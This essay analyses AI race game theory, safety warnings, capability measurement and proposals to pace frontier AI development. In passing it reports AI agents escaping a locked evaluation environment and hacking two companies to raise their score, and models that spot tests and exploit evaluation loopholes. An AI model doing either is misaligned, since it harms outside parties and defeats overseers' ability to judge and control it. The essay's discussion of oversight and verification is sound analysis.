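### More transparency with little trust

So far each firm has been sure that its rival is rational. Suppose instead that each firm is rational with probability *p* and otherwise never stops. Two rational firms can end the race by stopping together at an agreed time, or one can stop first and wait for the other to notice and follow.

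Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because the wait for the rival to follow is shorter. But it also undermines an agreement to stop together. At the agreed time, a firm can keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival really stopped. Slow confirmation discourages this, because the firm would take on a lot of unnecessary risk while it waited. When confirmation is quick, waiting adds little risk, so both firms wait and neither stops.

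With the numbers above and a *p* of about 8%, the results are as follows.

| Average time to notice a stop | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Rational firms can stop together, though an endless race is also an equilibrium |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | Every equilibrium is an endless race |
| Less than 0.56 | Stopping first can pay, which limits the chance of an endless race |

Even instant detection doesn't solve the problem completely. It only guarantees that two rational firms race forever at most 30% of the time.

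The harmful effect of transparency depends on trust being within a narrow range. By the paper's formulas, with the same numbers, faster detection can first hurt and then help only if *p* is between about 7% and 12%. Above that it only helps, and below about 5% no speed of detection can prevent an endless race. These percentages are so low because stopping safely is worth more than eight times as much to a firm as racing forever, so a firm would gamble on stopping even if there were only a small chance that its rival would follow. If stopping safely offered a smaller advantage, firms would need more trust. Nobody has measured how much AI companies trust each other in this sense, so an evaluator can't know whether a modest gain in transparency would do harm.

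A firm that halts development can resume the next day, although the model assumes it can't. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the ceiling might no longer hold, but the threat to resume might also persuade both to stop earlier. The danger might also persist after development stops, since a finished AI system can still cause harm. In that case, only growth in the risk would give firms a reason to stop. A severe but constant hazard wouldn't stop the race, because firms would face it whether or not they stopped and would have less future profit to protect.

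### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, removes both restrictions. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional readiness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Both firms face a hazard λ whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, even during a pause, and no risk otherwise.

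In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader holds back, usually by moving at speed *g* along the threshold, or by pausing if it is above it. Once level, they advance together at the speed of safety research. The leader has to let its rival catch up, which is hard for a company to accept. If capability is too far above the threshold, waiting is not worthwhile, and even firms that follow the pacing strategy race. If a measure is published late, it may therefore be too late for the firms to coordinate.

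Which equilibria exist depends on two comparisons. With α and β as before, and a hazard that is constant above the threshold:

- If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), but they face the hazard λ. Pacing can last only if λ is at least this large.
- If a slight leader slows to the speed of safety while its rival keeps racing, its own progress adds (1 − *g*)α less to the growth of its profits, but it avoids the hazard for a while. It would do this only if λ is larger than that.

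With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Two firms that start level at the threshold would both prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. In a similar example in the paper, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3396 from slowing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 from racing. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going. If safety research sped up to *g* = 0.6, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and endless racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9.

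### The lag between internal and public models

A company's best internal model is often stronger than anything it has released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, *L*, between building a capability and deploying it. Profits and risk depend on what the firms have deployed, which is also all that rivals can see. In the intermediate range of hazards, the firms sustain pacing by threatening to race. Each moves at speed *g* until it sees its rival breach the agreement, then races forever.

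A cheat can race for the whole lag before its rival sees anything. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, and because both firms race from that point on, it keeps the lead. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

1/*m* − e^(−*mL*) × [1/*m* − 1/(*m* + β(1 − *g*))], where *m* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ,

while pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). The longest lag at which pacing can last is the one that makes the two equal. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5 again, with *r* = 3.

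| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None; the firms race even without a lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Time has no natural unit here, but amounts of secrecy can still be compared. Firms that face a hazard of 0.9 can tolerate nearly seven times as much secrecy as firms that face a hazard of 0.6. Hidden progress therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. Firms race anyway if they think the technology is fairly safe, and they hold back even without seeing each other's work if they think it is very dangerous.

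A public score for a released model does not shorten the lag, since rivals can already test that model themselves. To help firms pace, someone would have to report on unreleased models, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could do this.

Information about unreleased models would also let a rival know exactly how close it is, and in the 2013 model that knowledge can lead matched teams to drop their precautions. The two kinds of model give different results for the same disclosure because they describe different contests. In the 2013 model the race ends when one team wins, while in Fudenberg and Koh's competition continues and both firms keep earning for as long as they avoid disaster. The 2013 model is closer to the situation of executives who expect AGI to give the first company a permanent and overwhelming advantage. Executives who expect to keep competing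 for decades have more to gain from mutual restraint and from being able to check it.

### When a warning is also news of progress

Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* considers a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and can choose to reveal it. A public warning lets defenders fix the weaknesses involved. But it also gives a rival reason to think the laboratory is ahead, because dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects. The rival then decides whether to bring forward its next research investment.

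The symbols, with values for a worked example, are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of laboratories with such evidence that are advanced | 0.8 |
| *u* | How likely the rival must think it that the sender is advanced before accelerating is worthwhile | 0.6 |
| *K*_H | An advanced laboratory's loss if the rival accelerates | 2 |
| *K*_L | Any other laboratory's loss if the rival accelerates | 1 |
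| *k* | The cost of preparing a warning, which varies evenly between 0 and *C* | – |
| *C* | The highest possible cost of preparing a warning | 4 |
| *b* | What the laboratory gains from warning, including any reward | 1.3 or 1.95 |
| *x* | The chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | To be found |

A laboratory warns if *b* is at least its cost *k* plus the loss it expects from the rival's response, which is *K*_H*x* or *K*_L*x*. Advanced laboratories expect to lose more, so they stay silent more often.

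Take *b* = 1.3. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. The rival would then put the chance that a sender was advanced at 0.8 and would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, advanced laboratories would expect to lose 2 in return for 1.3 and would all stay silent. Warnings would then come only from the others, and accelerating would be a mistake. In equilibrium, the rival accelerates just often enough to keep its belief at 0.6, where it doesn't mind either way. This happens when

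*x* = *b*/*b*†, with *b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*_H − *K*_L)/(*q* − *u*).

Here *b*†, the gain from warning at which this formula gives *x* = 1, is 2 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 1/0.2, or 2.6. Suppose a government offers a reward that raises *b* from 1.3 to 1.95.

| Among laboratories with evidence of the hazard | *b* = 1.3 | *b* = 1.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 7.5% | 11.25% |
| Other laboratories that warn | 20% | 30% |
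| All laboratories that warn | 10% | 15% |
| Rival's belief that a sender is advanced | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Warnings after which the rival accelerates | 50% | 75% |
| Hazards that lead to both a warning and acceleration | 5% | 11.25% |

The reward increases warnings by 50% but more than doubles acceleration. The rival's belief doesn't change, because both kinds of laboratory warn 50% more often. An official who checked only the number of warnings and how advanced their senders were would therefore miss the effect on the race. Ding shows that the belief stays exactly constant only if every rival has the same costs. If rivals differ, it rises somewhat, but by less than it would if they didn't respond.

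A law forcing every laboratory with such evidence to publish it would end selective publication. The rival's belief would then be 0.8, and the rival would accelerate every time. Defenders and the rival would both hear of every hazard.

### Confidential reports and accident risk

Suppose the laboratory can also report to defenders without the rival knowing. Confidential reporting reaches fewer defenders, so it is worth 1.75 instead of 1.95. An advanced laboratory that chooses it gives up 0.2 but avoids an expected loss of 2*x*. The laboratory is indifferent between the two routes at *x* = 0.1, so in equilibrium the rival accelerates after only 10% of public warnings, down from 75%.

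In this example, advanced laboratories report 44% of their findings, about 17% publicly and 26% confidentially, while the others report 46%, all publicly. Overall, defenders hear of 44% of hazards instead of 15%. The rival's belief after a public warning is still 0.6. If so many advanced laboratories switched to confidential reports that this belief fell, the rival would stop accelerating, and those laboratories would no longer have a reason to report confidentially. These results assume that confidential reports don't leak.

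Whether public warnings reduce accidents depends on two effects. Let σ be the amount by which the defenders' response lowers the chance of an accident, and *d* the amount by which the rival's acceleration raises it. On average, a warning changes the risk by *dx* − σ, so warnings help when

*x* < σ/*d*.

If σ is 3 percentage points and *d* is 5, each warning in the example lowers the risk by half a point when *b* is 1.3 and raises it by three-quarters of a point when *b* is 1.95.

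Ding also finds that voluntary warnings always reduce the total risk, whatever the values of σ and *d*, if a laboratory gains nothing from warning except a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. The laboratory must pay to prepare the warning and may lose business to its rival, so it would warn only if it expected the defenders' response to outweigh the rival's. This guarantee fails if the laboratory also gains a subsidy or good publicity, because it may then warn even when doing so makes an accident more likely. It also fails if warnings protect the laboratory's own customers while a faster race endangers other people.

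### Claude Mythos Preview

Ding's main example is Anthropic's announcement of April 7, 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally, but it gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. It also warned that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to less careful developers.

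Competitors learned much more from the announcement than that a hazard existed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In one test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published the same day, described a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Google, a direct competitor, was a launch partner and could try the model itself.

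More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unfixed, so it withheld their details. For some, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes that would later let it prove what it had known. Withholding the details protected computer users but did little to hide Anthropic's progress. Carlini and colleagues also wrote that nobody had trained the model specifically for these skills, which had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. That may have been the most useful sentence for a rival, because it suggested that any company improving its models in the ordinary way would get the same result.

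A week later, OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users, a variant of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* treated this as effectively a direct response to Anthropic. In an interview, OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing."

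The timing suggests, but can't show, that the announcement caused OpenAI's move. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the program had begun in February, the company's defenses had taken many months to build, and OpenAI was preparing for stronger models of its own in the next few months. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, judged the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. OpenAI would therefore have had reason to move quickly even if Anthropic had said nothing. To tell whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans, an outsider would need to see the plans from before April 7, which are private.

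The acceleration Ding has in mind would also be an earlier training run or a shift of researchers and computing power toward new capabilities. Offering security teams a more permissive model is neither, and it may even have lowered the risk. OpenAI also hadn't clearly caught up a month later. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the institute's tests in May.

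A case unrelated to safety offers better evidence of a company responding to news of progress. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports the company's account, in which its researchers heard rumors that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved and, on September 1, set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, whose own work the rumors concerned, told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem and changed its focus after learning of his results. On either account, an AI company redirected its effort within days because of a rumor that came with no proof or score. However, switching a model to another mathematics problem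 is quick, and bringing forward a large training run would take much longer.

### A measure that everyone can read in the same way

In all three models, the firms have better information than any AGI metric provides. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm may learn late that its rival has stopped, but it never gets a false report. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, capability is a single number, and both firms know the safety threshold on that scale. In Ding's model, everyone accepts the evidence of the hazard.

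Measurement errors could undermine an agreement to slow down. Suppose that two firms make such an agreement and will race forever after any sign of cheating. If they check each month with a measure that has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. They could forgive a single bad reading, but that would give a real cheat more time. With confidence intervals as wide as METR's, a firm could build a sizeable lead before anyone could confirm a breach from the scores. Flat scores are also hard to interpret, because they may mean that a rival has paused, that its research has stalled, or that the test has become too easy to register further gains.

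Anthropic had this last problem with Mythos Preview. The model had mostly exhausted the company's existing security benchmarks, so Carlini and colleagues had it search real software for unknown flaws. This gives convincing evidence of ability, but it is hard to turn into a scale that another company could use to rate its own model. Six weeks after the announcement, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) returned to measuring exploit development, the skill that had worried them most, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

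Even with an accurate scale, firms could disagree about what a score means for safety. In April, Anthropic wanted better safeguards before offering models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone. OpenAI thought its current kind of safeguards was enough for broad release of its existing models, and expected the same for the more powerful ones coming soon. The two companies were discussing different models, so they may not have disagreed about any particular one. But to coordinate their pace, they would have to agree on a safety threshold, which they can't determine from a measure of capability alone.

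## Why safety and governance need measurement

A company can set its own safety threshold without waiting for its rivals to agree on one. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage risks as their models get stronger, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). These documents typically name some dangerous abilities, set a capability threshold for each, and list the precautions the company must have in place before a model reaches that threshold. The company has to be able to measure an ability to tell when a model has reached the threshold for it.

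### Precautions at a threshold

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes how test results should affect a developer's decisions. The developer would test weaker models before a large training run and keep testing during it. If the results were worrying enough, it would delay or pause the run, change its training methods, or train a smaller model. Later results would help it decide whether to release the model, which guardrails to use, and how strongly to protect it from theft. The paper suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable of causing extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A capability test can therefore trigger precautions before anyone knows how the model will behave.

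The developer's safety and security staff need these results, as does someone independent who can check that they followed the framework. The test has to be precise only near the threshold, and how much precision matters there depends on who bears the burden of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established whether the model could seriously help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Because it could not rule this out, it applied stricter safeguards. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent much the same way that July. When uncertainty is enough to trigger precautions, a vague test makes them start earlier, which gives the company a reason to measure well. If precautions started only after someone had proved the danger, the company would benefit from a vague test.

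A general AGI score is of little use here, because two models could both score 60% on the 2025 definition of AGI while only one knew enough virology to be dangerous. But lawmakers may come to depend on capability tests too. Anthropic has proposed a law that would at first cover developers according to the computing power they use. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company eventually wants thresholds based on capability, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time.

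### Early warning for governments

Governments manage the economy with regular figures on inflation, but in 2021 they mostly learned about AI by calling experts together. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) thought this too slow and haphazard. They proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems repeatedly, so that officials could see changes over time. For example, if AI were getting better at attacking computers much faster than at defending them, a government could fund defence before the attacks came.

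They had some evidence that official measurement can find problems. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less well for some genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found large demographic differences in many of them.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such monitoring, AI would repeatedly surprise officials, who would respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They also expected private companies to pay for measures that suited their interests. The second prediction has partly come true, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and Google DeepMind funded the method for combining benchmarks on one scale.

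Whittlestone and Clark's proposal has a gap that matters more now than it did in 2021. In a footnote, they say that governments should look only at what an ordinary customer could see, with no special access to companies' internal work. A government that followed this advice in 2026 would learn about a model only on release, when the company had perhaps been using it for months. They also suggest paying for better tests in commercially important fields to speed up progress there. They regarded faster progress as a benefit, and the same tests would produce it along with the warnings.

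One of the two, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, still tracks such measures in his newsletter. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI system can improve an openly available model through further training, so rising scores are an early sign of AI speeding up AI research. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) reported scores of 9.9% for a model from September 2025, a best of 23.2% when the benchmark appeared in March, and a best of 44.7% in August 2026.

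Officials who want to know how much time they have can manage with a rough trend. Suppose that METR's time horizons are all wrong by a factor of 2.3, the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered. That is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, any forecast date would be off by a little over four months. A legislature that needs a year to pass a law can tolerate that error, but the trend would be useless for deciding whether to release a model next week. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in policies that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A trend line eases the dilemma by giving officials longer to prepare, but it doesn't show which policies would work.

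### Planning defences

People who defend against AI misuse need to know what kind of attack to expect more than how near AGI is. A hospital's network staff can patch a particular flaw, but they can't act on an index value of 162. Results must therefore be specific, and the people who can fix the problem must get them before attackers do. Anthropic took this approach with Mythos Preview.

Planning for economic disruption calls for a broader measure. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test whether AI systems can complete whole projects of paid computer work, and the center's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists informing policy as one of the index's purposes. A labour ministry deciding whether to expand retraining could use the index even if the scores were several points off. This use does not require secrecy, and job-seekers and trade unions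 have as much reason as the ministry to see the results.

### Could a metric be a fire alarm?

Some disagreements about AI are about values, but many depend on how soon AGI will arrive. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no sign short of AGI itself would settle that question. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care.

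Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so each tries to appear calm while watching the others do the same. A fire alarm ends this because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. It works even though, as he points out, most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door.

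He expected evidence about AGI to be always open to argument, like the smoke. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned at least as much about how easy chess was for machines as about how intelligent machines were becoming. AI will tend to complete first the impressive tasks whose difficulty people most overestimated, so a sceptic can always say that the latest one was easier than it looked. Experts' sense of difficulty doesn't help much either. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

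Like an alarm, a public measure with a fixed endpoint would be visible to everyone at the same time. But to work like an alarm, it would also need people to have accepted beforehand what a given score meant. The exchange between Jensen Huang and Gary Marcus over whether AGI had arrived went as Yudkowsky expected such arguments to go. But it isn't a fair test of whether a measure could settle such an argument, because neither man had a current score to cite.

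One reader of the essay observed that people leave when they hear a fire alarm partly because schools drill them to, and suggested choosing some fairly arbitrary advance in AI and training people to respond to it. Company frameworks work like such a drill. A manager who has already promised to delay a release at a certain score doesn't need to persuade colleagues that the danger is real, and has less reason to fear embarrassment. But a company can rewrite its own framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient.

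Scores can also get experts to commit to specific predictions. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI surely wouldn't do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One predicted that accuracy on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50–60% to 80–90%. Within months it had reached about 70%. That forecast was more useful than the panel's general opinion because anyone could check it.

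General questions can produce almost meaningless answers. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 researchers whose answers put full automation of human work 121 years away under one wording and 44 years away under a slightly different one. A benchmark at least gives everyone the same question. If one expert expects a score of 95% by 2028 and another expects 70%, the benchmark only needs to be accurate enough to distinguish those two scores. But both experts have to trust it, so each must be able to examine the tasks or have someone they trust do so.

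Events in 2026 suggest that Yudkowsky was too categorical. On July 28, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI progress might speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Each signatory could see hundreds of colleagues' names, which made it much safer to speak. OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its agents had broken out of a test, and many signatories could see from their own work how much research AI was taking over. No score prompted the statement. The signatories still disagreed about whether it was time to slow down, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

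### What the pacing campaign would have to measure

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but not yet to slow it. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives the full text of the letter. On September 3, the sponsors of three state AI laws asked the companies for a pacing plan that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

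In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators such as METR the same continuing access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Within hours, Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported pacing. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

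These proposals need several kinds of measurement, most of which don't involve a score for closeness to AGI. The embedded evaluators would need to see records and training runs so they could check whether a company had kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its training methods produce models that behave as intended. Checking a complete pause could be simpler, because inspectors would only have to establish that large numbers of chips weren't training new models.

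A speed limit on AI progress requires a fairly good measure of capability. Suppose companies agree to let the time horizon double only once a year, but one secretly continues at one doubling every 3.6 months. It would pull ahead of the agreed path by about 0.19 doublings a month. If measurements are reliable only to within a factor of two, inspectors would need about five months to be sure it was cheating, and they would have to test its unreleased models throughout. A limit on self-improvement would be harder to check. Anthropic estimates how much research Claude leads, but a regulator could hardly accept that estimate as proof of compliance because it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

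Inspectors from another country can't expect the access an employee has. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo uses the term "AI verification technologies" for tools that would let the United States and China limit development without simply trusting each other, and points to the technologies that made nuclear agreements possible. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because arms inspectors could count missiles, while a company's best algorithm might fit on a memory stick. Verification would probably have to focus on chips and data centres, which are much harder to hide, and a thorough inspection could expose secrets that a rival would like to have.

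Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that slowing down within the United States wouldn't be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, the hardest kind of measurement is also the most important. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead in that race when its chief executive offered a plan for slowing it. His objection is a good reason not to let companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Anthropic's own legislative proposal partly addresses this with a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't shop for the most lenient one.

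### Deterrence depends on seeing the rival

States might restrain each other by threat instead of agreement. Dan Hendrycks and others have proposed that the United States and China could each threaten to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres if it tried to race ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the idea as another way to sustain cooperation between the two countries. The threat can't work if neither state can tell whether the other is racing ahead.

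A simple calculation shows why. Let *G* be what a state gains from a secret sprint to AGI that succeeds, and *L* what it loses if its rival attacks its data centres. The rival notices a real sprint in time with probability *d*, and wrongly believes that there is one with probability *f*. Holding back then costs the state *fL* on average, and sprinting brings it (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*. The threat deters a sprint only if

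(*d* − *f*)*L* > (1 − *d*)*G*.

If a state would gain nine times as much from a successful sprint as it would lose from an attack, and there are no false alarms, its rival must catch more than 90% of sprints to deter it. False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a state that expects an attack whatever it does has less to lose by sprinting. If the gain is twice the loss and the rival catches 80% of sprints, deterrence fails once the chance of a false alarm exceeds 40%.

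A few officials and intelligence officers on each side need this information. To recognize a sprint early, they need to know about unreleased models, large training runs and perhaps a sudden silence from leading researchers. They also need some idea of how close to AGI is too close, or neither side will know what the other would attack. A public benchmark could help them agree on that threshold, but it wouldn't reveal a secret project, because a state hiding one wouldn't submit its model for testing.

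### When a result changes nothing

All these uses assume that someone acts on the result. A critic can argue that companies and governments will carry on despite an alarming score, so publishing it risks acceleration and brings no benefit. The cases from 2025 and 2026 partly support this objection.

Test results have often changed safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help for novices trying to make biological weapons. The companies still released those models. That spring, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert level in Google's tests that the company had set below its threshold for help with cyberattacks. The alert didn't delay the model's release, but Google said it was speeding up its work on protections, which is the purpose of an early alert.

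Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that by late July, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been suspended for weeks, and US officials had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and split its release into tiers. Governments are evidently willing to hold up a commercial product, even from a leading American company.

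The most dramatic response followed an accident during a cybersecurity evaluation. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score. Altman said that this forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. Amodei gave the incident and AI's growing ability to build its successors as his two reasons for supporting a slowdown. Neither man based his decision on the score that the agents were trying to raise.

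Laws have changed more slowly. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei described three state laws that Anthropic had supported, in California, New York and Illinois, as transparency legislation. He argued that the risks were now clear enough for binding rules, with technical tests for AI models like those for aircraft. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies instead signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two months later, Amodei was still proposing only principles for a law.

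Test results now lead to safeguards and increasingly affect releases, but they still rarely lead to binding law. They seem to matter most when someone has decided in advance how to respond to them. The companies had tied precautions to their tests for biological weapons, and they took those precautions. PostTrainBench had no such rule attached when its best score more than quadrupled in eleven months, and the company Intology presented the record as an achievement of its AI system, Locus. An evaluator who wants a measure to improve safety should therefore put as much effort into getting a government or company to commit to a response as into making the measure accurate.

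### False reassurance

A measure can also do harm by making a model look safer than it is. According to Clark, for example, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 34.1% on PostTrainBench without special software, below the 41.8% of the company's Fable 5. When Intology ran Opus 5 inside Locus, the model scored 44.7%. If a regulator had required extra precautions at 40%, Opus 5 would have passed when tested alone, although a customer could have exceeded the threshold by running it with better software.

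Models can also mislead testers. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A capability score cannot replace a test of whether a model will keep behaving well. One signatory of the July statement, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

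A clean result should reassure people more if the test is more likely to catch a real danger. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of having a certain dangerous ability, and the test never raises a false alarm.

| Chance that the test finds the ability if it is there | Remaining chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 80% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% |

A clean result on the weakest test barely changes the odds that the system is dangerous. If the company drops its safeguards because of that result, the public is less safe than if nobody had run the test.

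Testers' working conditions push results toward the bottom of this table. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Good tests have also become expensive. One firm wanted to build a harder security benchmark from undisclosed flaws, but one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

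Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says many of these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release comes too late, because a misaligned model can do damage during training or internal tests, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Embedded evaluators could help with access and timing, though they would still depend on the company's goodwill unless a law guaranteed their place.

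### Who has to see the results

Showing that a decision needs a measurement doesn't show that the measurement should be public, though people who defend publishing AGI metrics often argue as if it did. A developer can apply a capability threshold, and an auditor can check it, without anyone else learning the score. Software makers need to know about flaws in their products, and they are safer if they find out before the public does. Companies that have agreed to slow down need to convince each other and an inspector that they are complying. Two governments that deter each other need good intelligence, and publishing it might reveal how they got it.

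Other uses of measurement require publication. A measure can't warn people who never see it, and sceptics have no reason to be persuaded by a score they can't examine. Voters can't press for a law against a danger they have never heard of. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, wanted companies to be more open about their training, internal use of models and rate of progress, because he believed democratic decisions are impossible without information. Mowshowitz quotes his comments in full.

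Outside checking requires publishing some results, but not every detail. If only a company and its chosen evaluator see a result, other people have to trust both, and Chan's remark suggests why they might not. But the public can check an evaluator's honesty without seeing everything the evaluator sees. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. American bank examiners keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, while the Federal Reserve publishes the results of its stress tests. Similarly, an AI evaluator could announce that a model had crossed a threshold and whether the company had taken the required precautions, while keeping the test items, elicitation methods and exact score private.

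Many uses of measurement that need public results can rely on released models, which rivals can already test. Experts can settle a bet about progress almost as well with last month's models as with next month's, and a trend line for released models is enough to show voters where AI is heading. Uses that depend on unreleased models, such as verifying a slowdown or detecting a sprint, mostly require only a few people to know the results. The main exception is the case that concerned Wolfe, in which AI begins to do most of the research inside AI companies. Released models could then look ordinary while important changes happened out of public view, so voters would need to know something about unreleased models too.

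## How researchers have weighed the benefits against acceleration

Levin and Maas judged in 2020 that open metrics would probably do more good than harm, but they gave no figures. Paul Christiano gave some in July 2023, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. The team was testing agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them use tools and act step by step, and had to decide how much to publish. Christiano wanted it to publish more: its tasks, results, impressions of what agents did well and badly, and some details of agent design that were hard to separate from the results. He knew that many people who worried about an AI takeover thought such measurement did harm.

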